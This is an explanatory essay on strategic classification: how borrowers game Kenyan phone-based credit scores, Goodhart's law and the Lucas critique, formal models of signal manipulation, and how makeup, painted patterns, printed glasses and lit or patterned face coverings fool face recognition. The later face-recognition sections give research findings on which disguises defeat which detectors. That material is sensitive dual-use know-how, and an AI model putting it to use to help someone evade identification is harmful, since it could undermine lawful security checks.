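# How people evade and game machine inference, and what this does to the signals AI systems learn from

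## How machines infer facts about people, and how people respond

Lenders, employers, border agencies and websites use software to estimate things about people that nobody can observe directly, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a traveller is lying, or what a viewer would like to watch next. The software bases its estimates on what people show and do. Many people know or suspect this, and some change what they show and do to get a different result. Theoretical computer scientists call this strategic classification, security researchers treat it as a branch of adversarial machine learning (the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems), and economists have argued about a version of it since the 1970s.

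Grace, who works at a hospital in Nairobi and sells clothes on the side, borrows through Tala, a smartphone app that makes small, short-term loans to people without collateral. Tala's software analyses the data on a customer's phone and produces a credit score within about 20 seconds. *How calling your mother can help you get a micro-loan in Kenya*, published by How we made it in Africa, reports that the company found people who often rang their mothers, or who saved contacts under both first name and surname, were better risks, and that players of car-racing games repaid more reliably than players of zombie games. Grace knows that past loans count too. According to Cheney's *A look at digital credit in Kenya* (2018), she borrows every month, with no specific plan for the money, because she wants to be a "gold" member, a tier that can borrow up to 50,000 shillings (about $500).

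The hidden fact here is whether Grace will repay a loan she has not yet taken. Her calls, contacts, games and past repayments are *signals*, observable features or acts that carry information about the hidden fact. Tala's scoring software is an *inference system*, which estimates the hidden fact from observable data. Tala is the *operator*, which runs the software and uses its output to decide whether to lend. *Natural behaviour* is what Grace would do if nothing depended on whether anyone observed it, such as ringing her mother when she felt like it and borrowing when she needed stock.

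### What a model learns, and what it assumes

A scoring model starts from past cases whose outcomes the operator already knows. Tala had to create some of these. Amanda Donahue, then its vice president for east Africa, told *How we made it in Africa* that the company had lent to people it knew would not pay, just to see how their behaviour differed from that of people who did. The next stage is fairly standard. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) start with raw phone records, extract features that might be related to repayment, and use a learning algorithm to combine them into a prediction.

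The algorithm can use the correlation between saving surnames and repaying debts without an explanation for it, because the two went together in the records. Perhaps orderly people do both, or perhaps traders with many customers need the surnames to tell them apart. The operator then applies the finished model to new applicants. Standard methods treat the relation between behaviour and outcome as stable, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2018). They assume that the people in the old records and the new applicants come from one population and behave the same way. But a new applicant who has heard the rumour has a reason to think about surnames, which most people in the old records did not.

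The assumption that people will behave the same way under a new rule is understandable. Records from before a rule existed contain very little about how people will behave under it, so an algorithm that only fits those records has no basis for expecting a change. The assumption is also sometimes close enough to true, since a signal that nobody knows about, or that is too hard to fake, may keep working for a long time.

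### Four responses

A borrower who wants a better assessment than her natural behaviour would earn can withhold a signal, disguise it, game it, or improve the fact that the signal is used to infer.

Withholding means keeping data from the system. A loan applicant might decline to install the lender's app, or delete another lender's texts before she applies. Tala's app looks through messages for outstanding loans, so deleting them would be sensible to try. But she can't get the loan without the app, and if most applicants have a normal inbox, a lender may take an empty one as a bad sign.

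If she disguises the signal, the system still gets data, but the data no longer point to her or no longer show the part that matters. For example, she might apply from her sister's phone, which holds her sister's contacts and call history.

*Gaming* is changing a signal without changing the fact it stands for. For example, a loan applicant adds surnames to her contact list and replaces a zombie game with a racing game. Unlike with disguise, the system still reads these signals correctly, but they no longer help it predict whether she will repay.

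*Improvement* means changing the fact itself, so that the signal changes and remains accurate. A trader who saves each week until she can make her payments even in a slow month has become a better credit risk, and her record will come to show it. Björkegren and colleagues note that an exam may lead students to study and learn something general, which the examiner should welcome.

Withholding, disguise and gaming are all *countermeasures*, changes a person makes so that an inference system draws a different conclusion about them, or none. Improvement also leads to a different conclusion, but it does so by changing the fact that the system is trying to infer.

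The examples of the surnames and the sister's phone are invented, but interviewers in Kenya have recorded repeat borrowing, which is hard to classify as gaming or improvement. M-Shwari is a bank account that offers small loans and runs on the mobile-money network M-PESA. In 2014 CGAP, an organisation that works on financial services for poor people, interviewed some M-Shwari users. According to CGAP's *Digital Credit*, they borrowed, repaid and immediately borrowed again because they believed this would raise their loan limits.

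The customers were right about the rule. Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj (2026), in *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing*, explain that the bank computes a first credit score from the customer's M-PESA history and phone spending, converts it into a loan limit, and never updates the score. The limit, however, rises when the customer repays on time or saves in the account, and falls to zero on default. Each 30-day loan carries a fee of 7.5 percent, so borrowing 1,000 shillings just to build a record costs 75 shillings. This fee is a *manipulation cost*, meaning the money, effort or risk involved in moving a signal away from natural behaviour.

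Suppose two customers have each repaid six such loans on time. One used the loans to buy stock, sold it, and learned over the six months to keep the repayment money separate from her household money. The other left each loan unspent and returned it with 75 shillings added from her wages. Their loan records are identical, although the first customer has become better at managing loans and the second has only gamed the record. The bank may not learn the difference until it has raised both limits and one of them takes a loan large enough to strain her finances.

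The contrast between these two customers is too simple. The second has shown that she remembers due dates and has some cash to spare, and a lender might reasonably want to know both. (The formal models of distortion address when a countermeasure carries information of its own.) Grace fits neither description. She used a Tala loan to buy sweaters that she resold, but she also borrows to reach gold. An operator who sees only her repayments can't tell how much of a given month's loan was for business and how much was to build her repayment record, and Grace may not be able to either.

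The distinction between gaming and improving still matters in aggregate. If many customers game a signal, it gives the lender less information about who will repay, which is called *signal degradation*. The signal can stay as informative as it was when scores rise because many customers have improved.

### When evasion becomes an arms race

A race between people and the operator of an inference system is a repeated cycle. It begins when an inference has a consequence, such as a loan, a job interview or a search at the airport, which gives people a reason to learn how the operator makes its decisions. Sometimes the operator publishes the rule, but more often people work backwards from results. M-Shwari's customers see their loan limits but never their scores, so they use changes in the limit to guess how they are scored. Their knowledge was patchy, and only three of the M-Shwari borrowers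 CGAP interviewed could explain the loan fee and repayment period well. People then share their guesses. A quick web search by Björkegren and colleagues for the phrase "hack your credit score" returned more than 50,000 websites and 3,000 YouTube videos.

Once people discover an inference and adopt countermeasures, the operator may respond with a *counter-countermeasure*, a change made to defeat or detect them. According to Björkegren and colleagues, companies usually keep the rule secret and periodically refit the model on fresh data. But those data come from people who were already reacting to the old model. The new model gives less weight to signals that have become less predictive and more to others, which people then try to discover. This process may never settle. Secrecy is also hard to keep where customers compare notes or the law requires disclosure, as European data-protection law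 does for the logic of some automated decisions. Björkegren and colleagues instead propose a *strategy-robust rule*, a decision rule trained to allow for how people will react to it, which they tested with phone users in Kenya.

In an arms race, people change their behaviour because of a rule, the operator changes the rule in response, and people then adapt again. A single successful evasion shows only that a countermeasure exists. Useful evidence dates each change and ideally includes a comparison group that had nothing at stake. A lender's habit of refitting its model every quarter is not evidence of a race, and a fall in accuracy isn't conclusive, since a recession could cause one. It is stronger evidence if the signals that people know about and can easily change lose their predictive power while those that are obscure or hard to change keep theirs.

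The Kenyan stories from CGAP and Cheney describe discovery and countermeasures, but neither describes a lender changing its model in response.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Uneven decay also led the British economist Charles Goodhart to the law named after him. While working at the Bank of England around 1970, he estimated how the amount of money people hold depends on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, both for a narrow measure of money and for a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad measure as its gauge of monetary conditions, and it used Goodhart's results as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than its equation predicted. That equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, but the one for narrow money held up.

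Much the same happened in most developed countries, Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997), and the measure that broke down worst was almost always the central bank's preferred indicator. He attributes the British breakdown partly to banks, which had begun to compete hard for deposits. They offered such high rates that some customers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. This adds to broad money without anyone buying anything, and it closely resembles borrowing for the record.

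In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart writes that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". This describes a tendency without specifying its speed, size or mechanism, and Goodhart acknowledges that he based it on only limited empirical observation. He made the point as a joke at a conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in July 1975. The bank traces the first reference to "Goodhart's Law" to a paper on British monetary management in the 1976 conference volume.

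Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's own, because it drops his "tend to". Björkegren and colleagues, like many others, credit Strathern's wording to Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) apply the term to the over-optimisation of metrics in general, and concede in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that wider use may have left its meaning ambiguous.

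The American economist Robert Lucas reached a related conclusion through a single syllogism in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). An econometric model consists of the decision rules that people follow. People choose the rules that serve them best given how they expect prices, incomes or taxes to move. A change in policy alters how these move, so it alters people's decision rules and therefore the model.

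In one of Lucas's examples, an economist has learned from past data how a household's spending follows its income. During that period, any rise in income might not have lasted, so the household responded cautiously, and the fitted equation reflects that caution. The government then announces a permanent income supplement. If the household believes the announcement, it raises its spending in full at once, but the old equation predicts a gradual increase.

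Lucas thought forecasters could still do well over the next few quarters if they kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, and he expected them to get better. But he held that using the same equations to compare untried policies was invalid, however accurate their forecasts had been. He credited Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman with most of the idea.

The law and the critique differ, though people often treat them as one thing. Goodhart thinks *Goodhart's law* contains the core of the critique and is rather more general, because the authorities' behaviour can change as well as the public's. Officials who have set a target want to be seen to meet it, and may look away when they notice someone manipulating the figures. A loan officer with a quota for "good" scores would be in the same position. But the critique is broader in another respect, because it applies to any change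 of policy, including one with no target measure. It also doesn't require anyone to cheat, since the household that spends its supplement is behaving honestly.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, calls Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, because Lucas lets forecasters build people's likely reactions into the model. Strategy-robust rules attempt this in machine learning. But Lucas held that outsiders can predict how people will respond only if both sides share a view of what the policy is, so he concluded that policy makers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". Lenders who keep their scoring rules secret instead rely on applicants not knowing them.

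An *alignment signal* is human behaviour, such as ratings, choices or conversations, from which an AI system learns what people want. Here the hidden fact is a preference and the operator is the developer. The people who supply the signal can withhold, disguise or game it, as borrowers do.

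## How much information survives when people distort a signal

Suppose a lender raises the loan limits of people who make more phone calls, and its borrowers find out. Some of them will start making unnecessary calls. The lender's records now mix each borrower's natural calling with the calls she added to raise her limit, and only the natural part helps predict repayment. Whether the lender can still recover the natural part depends mostly on how much the added calling varies between borrowers.

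### The best response to a linear rule

A standard model of signal distortion combines a linear rule with a quadratic cost, as Björkegren and colleagues do in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, the 2023 version of the paper that proposed strategy-robust rules. Let x be the signal, here calls per week, and n its natural level. The rule pays a person α + βx, where α is a fixed amount everyone gets and β, the weight on the signal, is what one more unit of x earns. Moving x away from n costs the person (c/2)(x − n)², where c is larger for people who find x harder to change.

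The person chooses x to maximise α + βx − (c/2)(x − n)². Each extra unit of x brings in β, however far she has already gone. The next small step costs c(x − n) per unit, which is nothing at her natural level and grows with the distance. She stops where the two are equal, so

x = n + β/c.

She shifts the signal by β/c, so people move a signal more when it counts for more and when it costs less to move. Neither α nor n affects the size of the shift. Someone who naturally calls all day adds as many calls as someone who rarely does, because the model assumes that the cost depends only on the distance moved. It also assumes that a very small shift costs almost nothing, which implies that everyone games at least a little. The shift earns her β²/c and costs her half of that.

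### Equal and unequal shifts

Suppose the operator wants to predict natural behaviour, which has a variance of 1. Consider first the case where β = 1 and everyone has c = 1. Everyone's signal rises by 1. An operator who doesn't correct for this overestimates everyone by 1, but the order of people and the gaps between them stay the same. Subtracting 1 recovers natural behaviour exactly, so no information is lost even though everyone has gamed the signal.

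The gaming is still wasteful, because each person has spent ½ and gained nothing once the operator corrects for the shift. Yet anyone who stops alone looks worse than she is. The waste can be far larger in a contest with one prize. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, find that N candidates in a winner-take-all signalling tournament waste (N − 1)/N of the surplus, or nine tenths with ten candidates.

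Suppose instead that half of the people have c = 1 and the other half cannot move at all, perhaps because they can't afford the airtime, and that this has nothing to do with how much they naturally call. Half now add β and half add nothing. A borrower with a signal of 2 might be a natural 2 who can't move, or (at β = 1) a natural 1 who has. An addition that is equally likely to be 0 or β has a variance of β²/4, so the variance of the signal is 1 + β²/4, of which only the 1 comes from natural behaviour. The best straight-line prediction therefore explains this share of the variance in natural behaviour:

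1 / (1 + β²/4).

That is 0.8 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 2. People game half as much on average as when everyone could move, yet the operator loses information that it previously kept. The loss comes from people's unequal ability to game, since gaming need not destroy information by itself.

The same calculation works for any share of people who can move. If either a tenth or nine tenths of people can move, the operator still explains about 92 percent of the variance at β = 1. So when a trick spreads by word of mouth, the signal is least informative when about half the population knows the trick, and it may recover as the rest learn it.

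These shares apply to straight-line predictions. At β = 4 the formula gives a share of only 0.2. But if natural behaviour follows a bell curve, the signals form two clumps four standard deviations apart, so an analyst can mostly tell who has moved, and a curved prediction explains a share of more than 0.7. Real populations probably seldom split so neatly, and where ability varies smoothly there are no clumps.

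A signal with a ceiling can also lose information when everyone games it equally. When everyone prepares for a test and many reach full marks, the test no longer separates the best candidates from the good ones.

### Muddled information and the case for a smaller weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, people differ in their natural action and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise the action. Observers see only the action. As the stakes rise, or the action becomes easier to manipulate, observers learn more from it about people's gaming ability and less about their natural action.

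They also find that showing the action to more observers can make it less informative for those who already see it. In the worked example, if a landlord starts to reward the same phone calls as the lender, and each gives them a weight of 1, borrowers face a total weight of 2. The share of variance that the lender can explain then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the lender has changed nothing.

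An operator who understands this has a reason to put less weight on the signal. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask what weight minimises the average squared gap between the operator's estimate and a person's natural behaviour. In their numerical example, natural behaviour and gaming ability both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The table gives the weights and what the paper's formulas imply for each, provided the operator sets the fixed amount α correctly.

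| Rule | Weight β | Share of variance the signal can explain | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Optimum | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

The naive operator takes its weight from data collected before anyone had a reason to game the signal. In this example, it does no better than an operator who ignores the signal and gives everyone the average. The fixed point is a lower weight that retraining on fresh data would not change, although repeated retraining does not always reach a fixed point. The best weight is lower than both the naive weight and the fixed point.

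At the fixed point the weight fits the data perfectly, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. The lower weight also reduces gaming, and the information this adds outweighs the small loss in fit. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight always lies between zero and any positive fixed point. In the worked example where half the people are unable to move, the fixed point is about 0.85 and the best weight is about 0.77.

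A weight of 0.59 is hard to maintain. Once people have responded to it, the data they produce would justify 0.74, but raising the weight brings the gaming back. A dominant search engine can perhaps resist raising it, but a small lender probably can't, because rivals who use the data fully will price loans more accurately. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to settle at the fixed point. Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) considers an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, that turns the raw signals into a score. Decision-makers who see only a coarser score cannot overreact to the details, so their predictions can improve.

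An exception arises when people with high natural levels tend to be less able or willing to game the signal. Sellers of good products, for example, may be less willing to buy fake reviews. Mild gaming then narrows the gaps between sellers' ratings, and the best weight can be above 1 because the operator has to widen those gaps again.

### When the ability to game is informative

The ability to game a signal can itself be what the operator wants to measure. In signalling models like the one the economist Michael Spence introduced in 1973, people with more of the hidden quality find it easier to raise the signal. They raise it further, so the ranking is preserved and the operator can still match each person to the right outcome. Differences in gaming ability make the signal less informative when they don't line up with differences in the hidden quality.

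Intermediate cases are probably common. An employer, for example, may value both what an applicant can do already and the capacity to prepare hard for a test. Frankel and Kartik model an operator who values a mixture of natural behaviour and gaming ability. They find that once gaming ability's share of the mixture passes a tipping point, the operator should put more weight on the signal than at the fixed point. The tipping point is about 38 percent when the two traits are unrelated and the manipulability of the signal is set at 1.

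Brazil provided a largely unplanned test of this. Its national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, began as a measure of how well high schools were doing, and many students took it even though the result had little effect on their own prospects. In 2009 the federal universities, which are free and highly selective, began replacing their own entrance exams with it. Some switched at once and others took five years or more. Since most Brazilians attend university in their home state, similar students in different states took the same exam with very different stakes.

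In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) compared how exam results changed in states that switched early and late, using data on about 2.5 million final-year students at schools that took part in the exam throughout. Higher stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public schools by roughly 10 percent. Private students' scores rose, by 0.14 standard deviations in mathematics, while public students' scores in the core subjects did not change significantly. The rise was especially large at private schools with a test-preparation curriculum. This looks like unequal gaming, which one would expect to make the scores less informative.

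Yet the scores became more informative. Their correlation with whether students stayed in college and graduated rose by 10 to 30 percent, depending on the measure. It also rose among students on the same college programmes, so admission to better universities does not fully explain the increase. Private students improved across a broad range of skills, and most in those that best predicted college results. The earnings data came too early in people's careers to be conclusive.

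This does not contradict the theorem in *Muddled Information*, which is about how much an action reveals about natural behaviour. The universities wanted to predict success in college, and the ability to prepare for a hard exam evidently helps in college too. Some of the gain may also come from ordinary effort, since a student has little reason to concentrate on an exam that has no consequences for her. The finding is specific to a long exam with a wide syllabus and gives no reason to expect the same of surnames in a contact list.

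### Strategic classification

Many decisions are yes or no, and computer scientists have mostly studied these. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school could choose its pupils by the number of books in their homes, but that number would stop being useful once parents filled their homes with books that nobody reads.

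The paper describes a game between a Jury, the operator, and a Contestant, representing all the applicants the Jury classifies. The Jury moves first and publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each set of features. The Contestant sees the rule and may change the features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by being accepted and will change their features only if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The Jury's score is the share of applicants it classifies correctly according to their original features.

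Say the school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and a book costs 0.1. A family will then buy up to 19 books to get in. If the school sets the bar at 50, every family that started with 31 or more gets in. If it sets the bar at 69, it admits exactly the families that started with 50 or more, though those with 50 to 68 have to buy books they didn't want.

This works because every family faces the same price and the school knows that price. If some families can get second-hand books at half the price, no single bar sorts everybody correctly, which is the same problem as in the linear example. In the harder version of Hardt and colleagues' game, the Jury doesn't know who truly qualifies and must learn this from labelled examples, but it still knows the cost function. The Contestant always knows the published rule and responds to it perfectly.

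How hard it is to find a good rule depends on the form of the cost function. Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if it assigns one number to where you end up and another to where you started, and the cost of the change is the first minus the second, or zero if that is negative. Book buying has a cost of this form. For separable costs, they give an efficient algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy. For general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no polynomial-time method finds even a locally optimal rule unless P = PLS, a similar equality between complexity classes.

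These are worst-case results, and an operator may do well enough with a rough model. Hardt and colleagues tested their classifier on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using guesses at how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature. Removing a link to malware, for example, is a large loss because the link is the point of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one when there was only a little gaming, and even when the guesses were far off.

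### Gaming, improvement and causes

Because the Jury tries to classify people by their original features, the game treats every change as gaming. It assumes that true outcomes stay the same when people change their features, but a child might read the new books and learn from them. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies this as one of the field's key assumptions and develops a learning method that doesn't rely on it.

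In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) formally distinguish gaming from improvement for a whole population. They compare the average of the target, which is the fact the operator wants to predict, before and after people respond to a rule. If the average rises, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, it encourages gaming.

Their running example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, which are programs that anyone may use and modify. Applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing teaches people to program better, the company's applicants improve. But if good programmers just tend to contribute more, the company gets more contributions without getting better applicants. The company's old records can look the same in both cases, because skill and contributions are correlated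 in each.

Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure for finding rules that make people improve could also be used to discover causes. The procedure would take such records, along with how hard each feature is to change, and either return a rule that makes people improve or report that none exists. A researcher could test whether contributions raise skill by making skill the target and letting people change only their contributions. The procedure would return a rule if contributions raise skill and report that none exists if they don't. Running one such test for each link between variables would give the direction of every link. The proof assumes that whenever one thing causes another, some change to the first would raise the second.

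Observational records cannot in general show which way causes run, so no method that uses only these records can reliably identify which rules will make people better. An operator can still run an experiment, or may know enough about programming to be fairly sure without one.

Miller and colleagues show that using only signals that cause the target is too simple a rule. A high score on a coding test is a result of skill and doesn't make anyone a better programmer. But rewarding the score encourages people to learn to program if that is the easiest way to raise it, and to cheat if buying the answers is easier. The operator therefore has to know how much effort or money each way of raising a signal takes, as well as whether the signal causes the target.

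*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that people often act on things the operator never observes, which then change the signal, so labelling the signal as causal or not is sometimes meaningless. The two M-Shwari customers with identical loan records illustrate this, since only one of them had become better at managing loans. The objection seems right about labelling signals, but it doesn't affect the definition of improvement, which depends on what happens to the target.

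### What people know about the rule

Almost all of these models assume that people know the rule, but people often understand it only partly, as M-Shwari's customers did. In the linear model, someone who believes that the weight is b shifts her signal by b/c, whatever the true weight is. Differences in belief therefore make the signal less informative, just as differences in cost do.

Suppose that everyone has c = 1 and the true weight is 1, but only half the people know the weight and the rest think that calls don't count. This produces the same data as the example where half couldn't move, so the share of variance explained is again 0.8. It would be 1 if either nobody or everybody knew the rule. When c is the same for everyone, publishing the rule therefore preserves more information than letting only half the people know it.

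*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who start with beliefs about which of several rules is in force. The operator can truthfully tell them that the rule belongs to a smaller set. Choosing the most useful set is NP-hard if the beliefs can take any form. Mistaken beliefs can also change who benefits. In Chen and Jin's model of test-optional college admissions, some applicants with otherwise strong records underestimate the penalty for withholding a test score. This lets the college admit more applicants who have weaker records but report their scores.

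The best evidence on how much knowledge matters comes from Kenya, where Björkegren and colleagues gave 1,557 people an app that paid them for using their phones in particular ways, and varied how much they were told about the rule that set the payments. Disclosing the rule reduced predictive performance by 17 percent on average for standard rules and 6 percent for strategy-robust ones. Correcting a constant would not have repaired the damage, because people differed substantially in how good they were at gaming. Those who called themselves tech-savvy found it easier to change their behaviour, but much of the variation was unrelated to any recorded characteristic, so an operator could not simply look up who was good at gaming and adjust for it.

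## Hiding faces from cameras

Someone walking past a camera seldom knows whether software is analysing the video, which software it is, or whether it has recognised her. She usually has to choose a disguise without knowing how well it will work, whereas the phone users in Kenya who learned their scoring rule could work out what each change would earn them. The disguise may also have to keep working for years, because the operator can store the video and search it again with a better model.

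### From an image to a name

Face recognition takes four steps, which Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) set out in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*. In detection, software scans the image and draws a box around each face. In alignment, it locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and uses them to produce a frontal, evenly lit view. In feature extraction, it converts the face into a list of typically 512 to 2,048 numbers. In matching, it compares this list with lists from earlier photographs. A phone compares the face only with its owner's, while a police search compares it with every face in a database.

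Software often compares two lists by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The operator sets a threshold and counts any score above it as a match. Suppose two ordinary photographs of the same woman score 0.7 and the threshold is 0.4. If face paint lowers her score to 0.5, the software still recognises her. The same paint would prevent her from unlocking a phone with a threshold of 0.6.

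Makeup that prevents detection stops the process, because the later steps have no face to work on. With patterned glasses or face paint, the software usually still finds a face but extracts different numbers from it. People who alter their photographs before posting them are instead targeting the stored images that new ones are compared with. Few disguises target alignment alone, though anything that hides the eyes or the bridge of the nose may disrupt it. Much of the clothing sold for evading cameras targets systems that detect people or objects rather than faces.

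### CV Dazzle and the detector it was built for

The artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle (short for computer vision dazzle) in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. The name comes from the bold patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War to hide their size and direction. Harvey designed it to hide faces from the Viola-Jones detector, which most face recognition systems then used. The detector scores the light and dark areas in each part of an image through 20 to 25 stages and rejects any part that scores too low.

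To find out which features triggered the detector, Harvey used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate images and keeps the ones that score best. The resulting faces had dark areas around the eyes, left-right symmetry, a steady bridge of the nose and a shadow beneath it. The looks in Harvey's *CV Dazzle* therefore put light makeup on areas that were dark in these faces, hang hair across the bridge of the nose and make the two halves of the face differ, though people can still see a face.

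Harvey tested five looks against four versions of the detector and blocked it in 19 of the 20 combinations. The tests used still photographs with a pose and lighting much like a passport picture, and Harvey warns that overhead light would move the shadows and change the result.

Between about 2013 and 2016, security systems replaced Viola-Jones with convolutional neural networks, which learn what a face looks like from large collections of examples. Reversing a few shadows does not exploit any particular weakness in these networks. Harvey has advised against the original looks since 2016, and in 2020 designed two new ones that disturb the geometry of the face. Harvey argues that CV Dazzle was always a method for finding the weak points of a given algorithm, and that critics who say it doesn't work have mostly tried an old pattern on a new system. That seems fair, but the method requires a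 copy of the algorithm to test, which a passer-by rarely has. Harvey also caused some of the confusion by promising protection from "face detection, tracking and recognition" in a 2010 thesis notice, although the looks attacked only detection.

Protesters in the United States took an interest in the makeup in 2020, after the killing of George Floyd. Martayla Poellinitz, a makeup artist in Pittsburgh, needed five attempts, the last with press-on gems, before her iPhone failed to recognise her, according to Digital Trends' *‘Dazzle’ makeup won’t trick facial recognition. Here’s what experts say will*. A phone is a poor stand-in for a police search, though. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), who tested face paint on volunteers for *Adversarial Camouflage*, heard from several that their phones would not unlock either. They suspect that phones have strict thresholds because letting in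 a stranger is such a costly mistake. An investigator who only wants a list of possible matches can accept a much weaker resemblance. (It could also go the other way: in a database of a billion people many faces are nearly alike, so a modest change might be enough to lose someone.)

Harvey's own advice that year was "You can just wear a mask now." But the Chinese company Hanwang was already offering cameras that it said could identify people in masks.

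### Patterns computed from a model

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues took a more mathematical approach in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printing glasses frames with bright colours that looked random but were calculated to fool face recognition. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, so anyone with a copy of it can calculate which small change of colour at each point on the frame would lower the wearer's score or raise someone else's. Repeating this many times produces a pattern that can make the software miss the wearer or mistake them for a chosen person. Sharif's group photographed people in fixed positions under good light, where fooling the software is much easier than on a street.

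The calculation applies only to one network. Another network, trained on different photographs or built differently, may recognise faces just as well from different details, and then the pattern will not work against it.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured how well such patterns carry over from one network to another. They used only stripes and chevrons that a person could paint, and had a computer adjust the width, angle and colours until a single pattern worked as well as possible on many faces. Stripes tuned on a version of FaceNet, an older network, cut that network's recognition of digitally altered photographs to 0.1 percent. The same stripes left recognition at 74 percent for TransFace, which uses the newer transformer design. Some networks are also easier to fool than others, whichever network the pattern was tuned on. Chevrons tuned on TransFace cut one network's recognition to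 42 percent, compared with 51 percent for chevrons tuned on that network itself.

Then the researchers painted 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. In computer-generated pictures of painted faces, their best pattern reduced average recognition across ten models to 26 percent. On real faces the figure was 80 percent, compared with 99.5 percent without paint and 95 percent with a random pattern. Recognition fell to 49 percent for one FaceNet model but stayed above 90 percent for all three transformers. The conditions favoured the software, since the light was good and the researchers took each person's painted and unpainted photographs on the same day. A reference photo several years old would probably have made the painted faces harder to recognise. Still, the pattern worked so much less well on real faces than in simulation that any purely simulated result is doubtful.

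Natural-looking makeup can also work well against face recognition. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment in which Nitzan Guetta and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University used an algorithm to decide where to apply it. Their two-camera system identified people in 47.57 percent of frames without makeup, 33.73 percent with makeup applied at random and 1.22 percent with the designed makeup. This is the best result of any of these face disguises, although the system already failed to identify people without makeup in more than half of the frames. At 1.22 percent, the system would still identify someone in two or three of every 200 frames, and whether that triggers an alert depends on how many matches the operator requires.

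### A test of disguises on moving people

Petrelli and colleagues asked six product designers what they would do if they did not want to be recognised, and told them nothing about how the software works. The designers came up with 120 ideas in a two-hour workshop. The researchers combined similar ones, built mock-ups of 50 and tried them on themselves in 2021. Nineteen worked against every set-up they had. Most makeup failed, and so did masks that covered only the nose and mouth. All the successful ones hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose.

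These led to seven disguises that volunteers could wear comfortably. Three were snoods (tubes of thin, stretchy fabric pulled up over the face) printed with crosses, blobs or lines. The other four were safety goggles (a researcher had noticed that a dusty pair stopped a phone from unlocking), glasses with small lights along the frame, a "halo hat" with white lights under the brim, and a cap that cast moving coloured lights on the face.

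In a first trial, 14 white volunteers walked through a hall, a corridor and a mock control gate. The software did badly in the hall and the corridor, where the camera looked down from above or the light kept changing. The main experiment therefore used only the gate, where the camera faces people directly and hiding is hardest. It had 39 participants: 22 white, 9 from India and 8 from Nigeria. The study calls the last two groups brown and black. Each person walked up to the camera bare-faced and in ten disguise conditions, which included three items with lights, each tested both on and off. This produced 429 clips.

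The researchers ran every clip through 54 configurations of DeepFace, an open-source system, combining three face detectors, six recognition models and three measures of distance between faces. The database held one portrait of each participant. Because the software's answer usually varies between frames, they used the most frequent name for each clip. In January 2024 they ran the same clips through three newer models. The table shows the percentage of people the best configuration identified correctly, with the lights on where there were any.

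| Disguise | White, 2023 | White, 2024 | Brown, 2023 | Brown, 2024 | Black, 2023 | Black, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Glasses with lights | 59 | 73 | 89 | 100 | 62 | 88 |
| Halo hat | 55 | 45 | 78 | 100 | 75 | 88 |
| Snood with crosses | 48 | 95 | 56 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Snood with blobs | 33 | 90 | 33 | 89 | 25 | 50 |
| Snood with lines | 18 | 76 | 33 | 100 | 25 | 62 |
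| Goggles | 40 | 68 | 44 | 89 | 43 | 38 |

Each figure in the table comes from the configuration that worked best for that disguise and group, so these are upper limits. An operator has to choose one configuration without knowing who will appear or what disguise they will wear. When Petrelli and colleagues fixed a single strong configuration in 2024, it recognised none of the eight black participants wearing the lined snood, compared with 62 percent in the table.

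Picking the best of many configurations also inflates the score through luck. If 54 unrelated configurations each had a 50% chance of correctly naming each of eight people, the best would get at least seven right more than 80% of the time. The real configurations share models and clips, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

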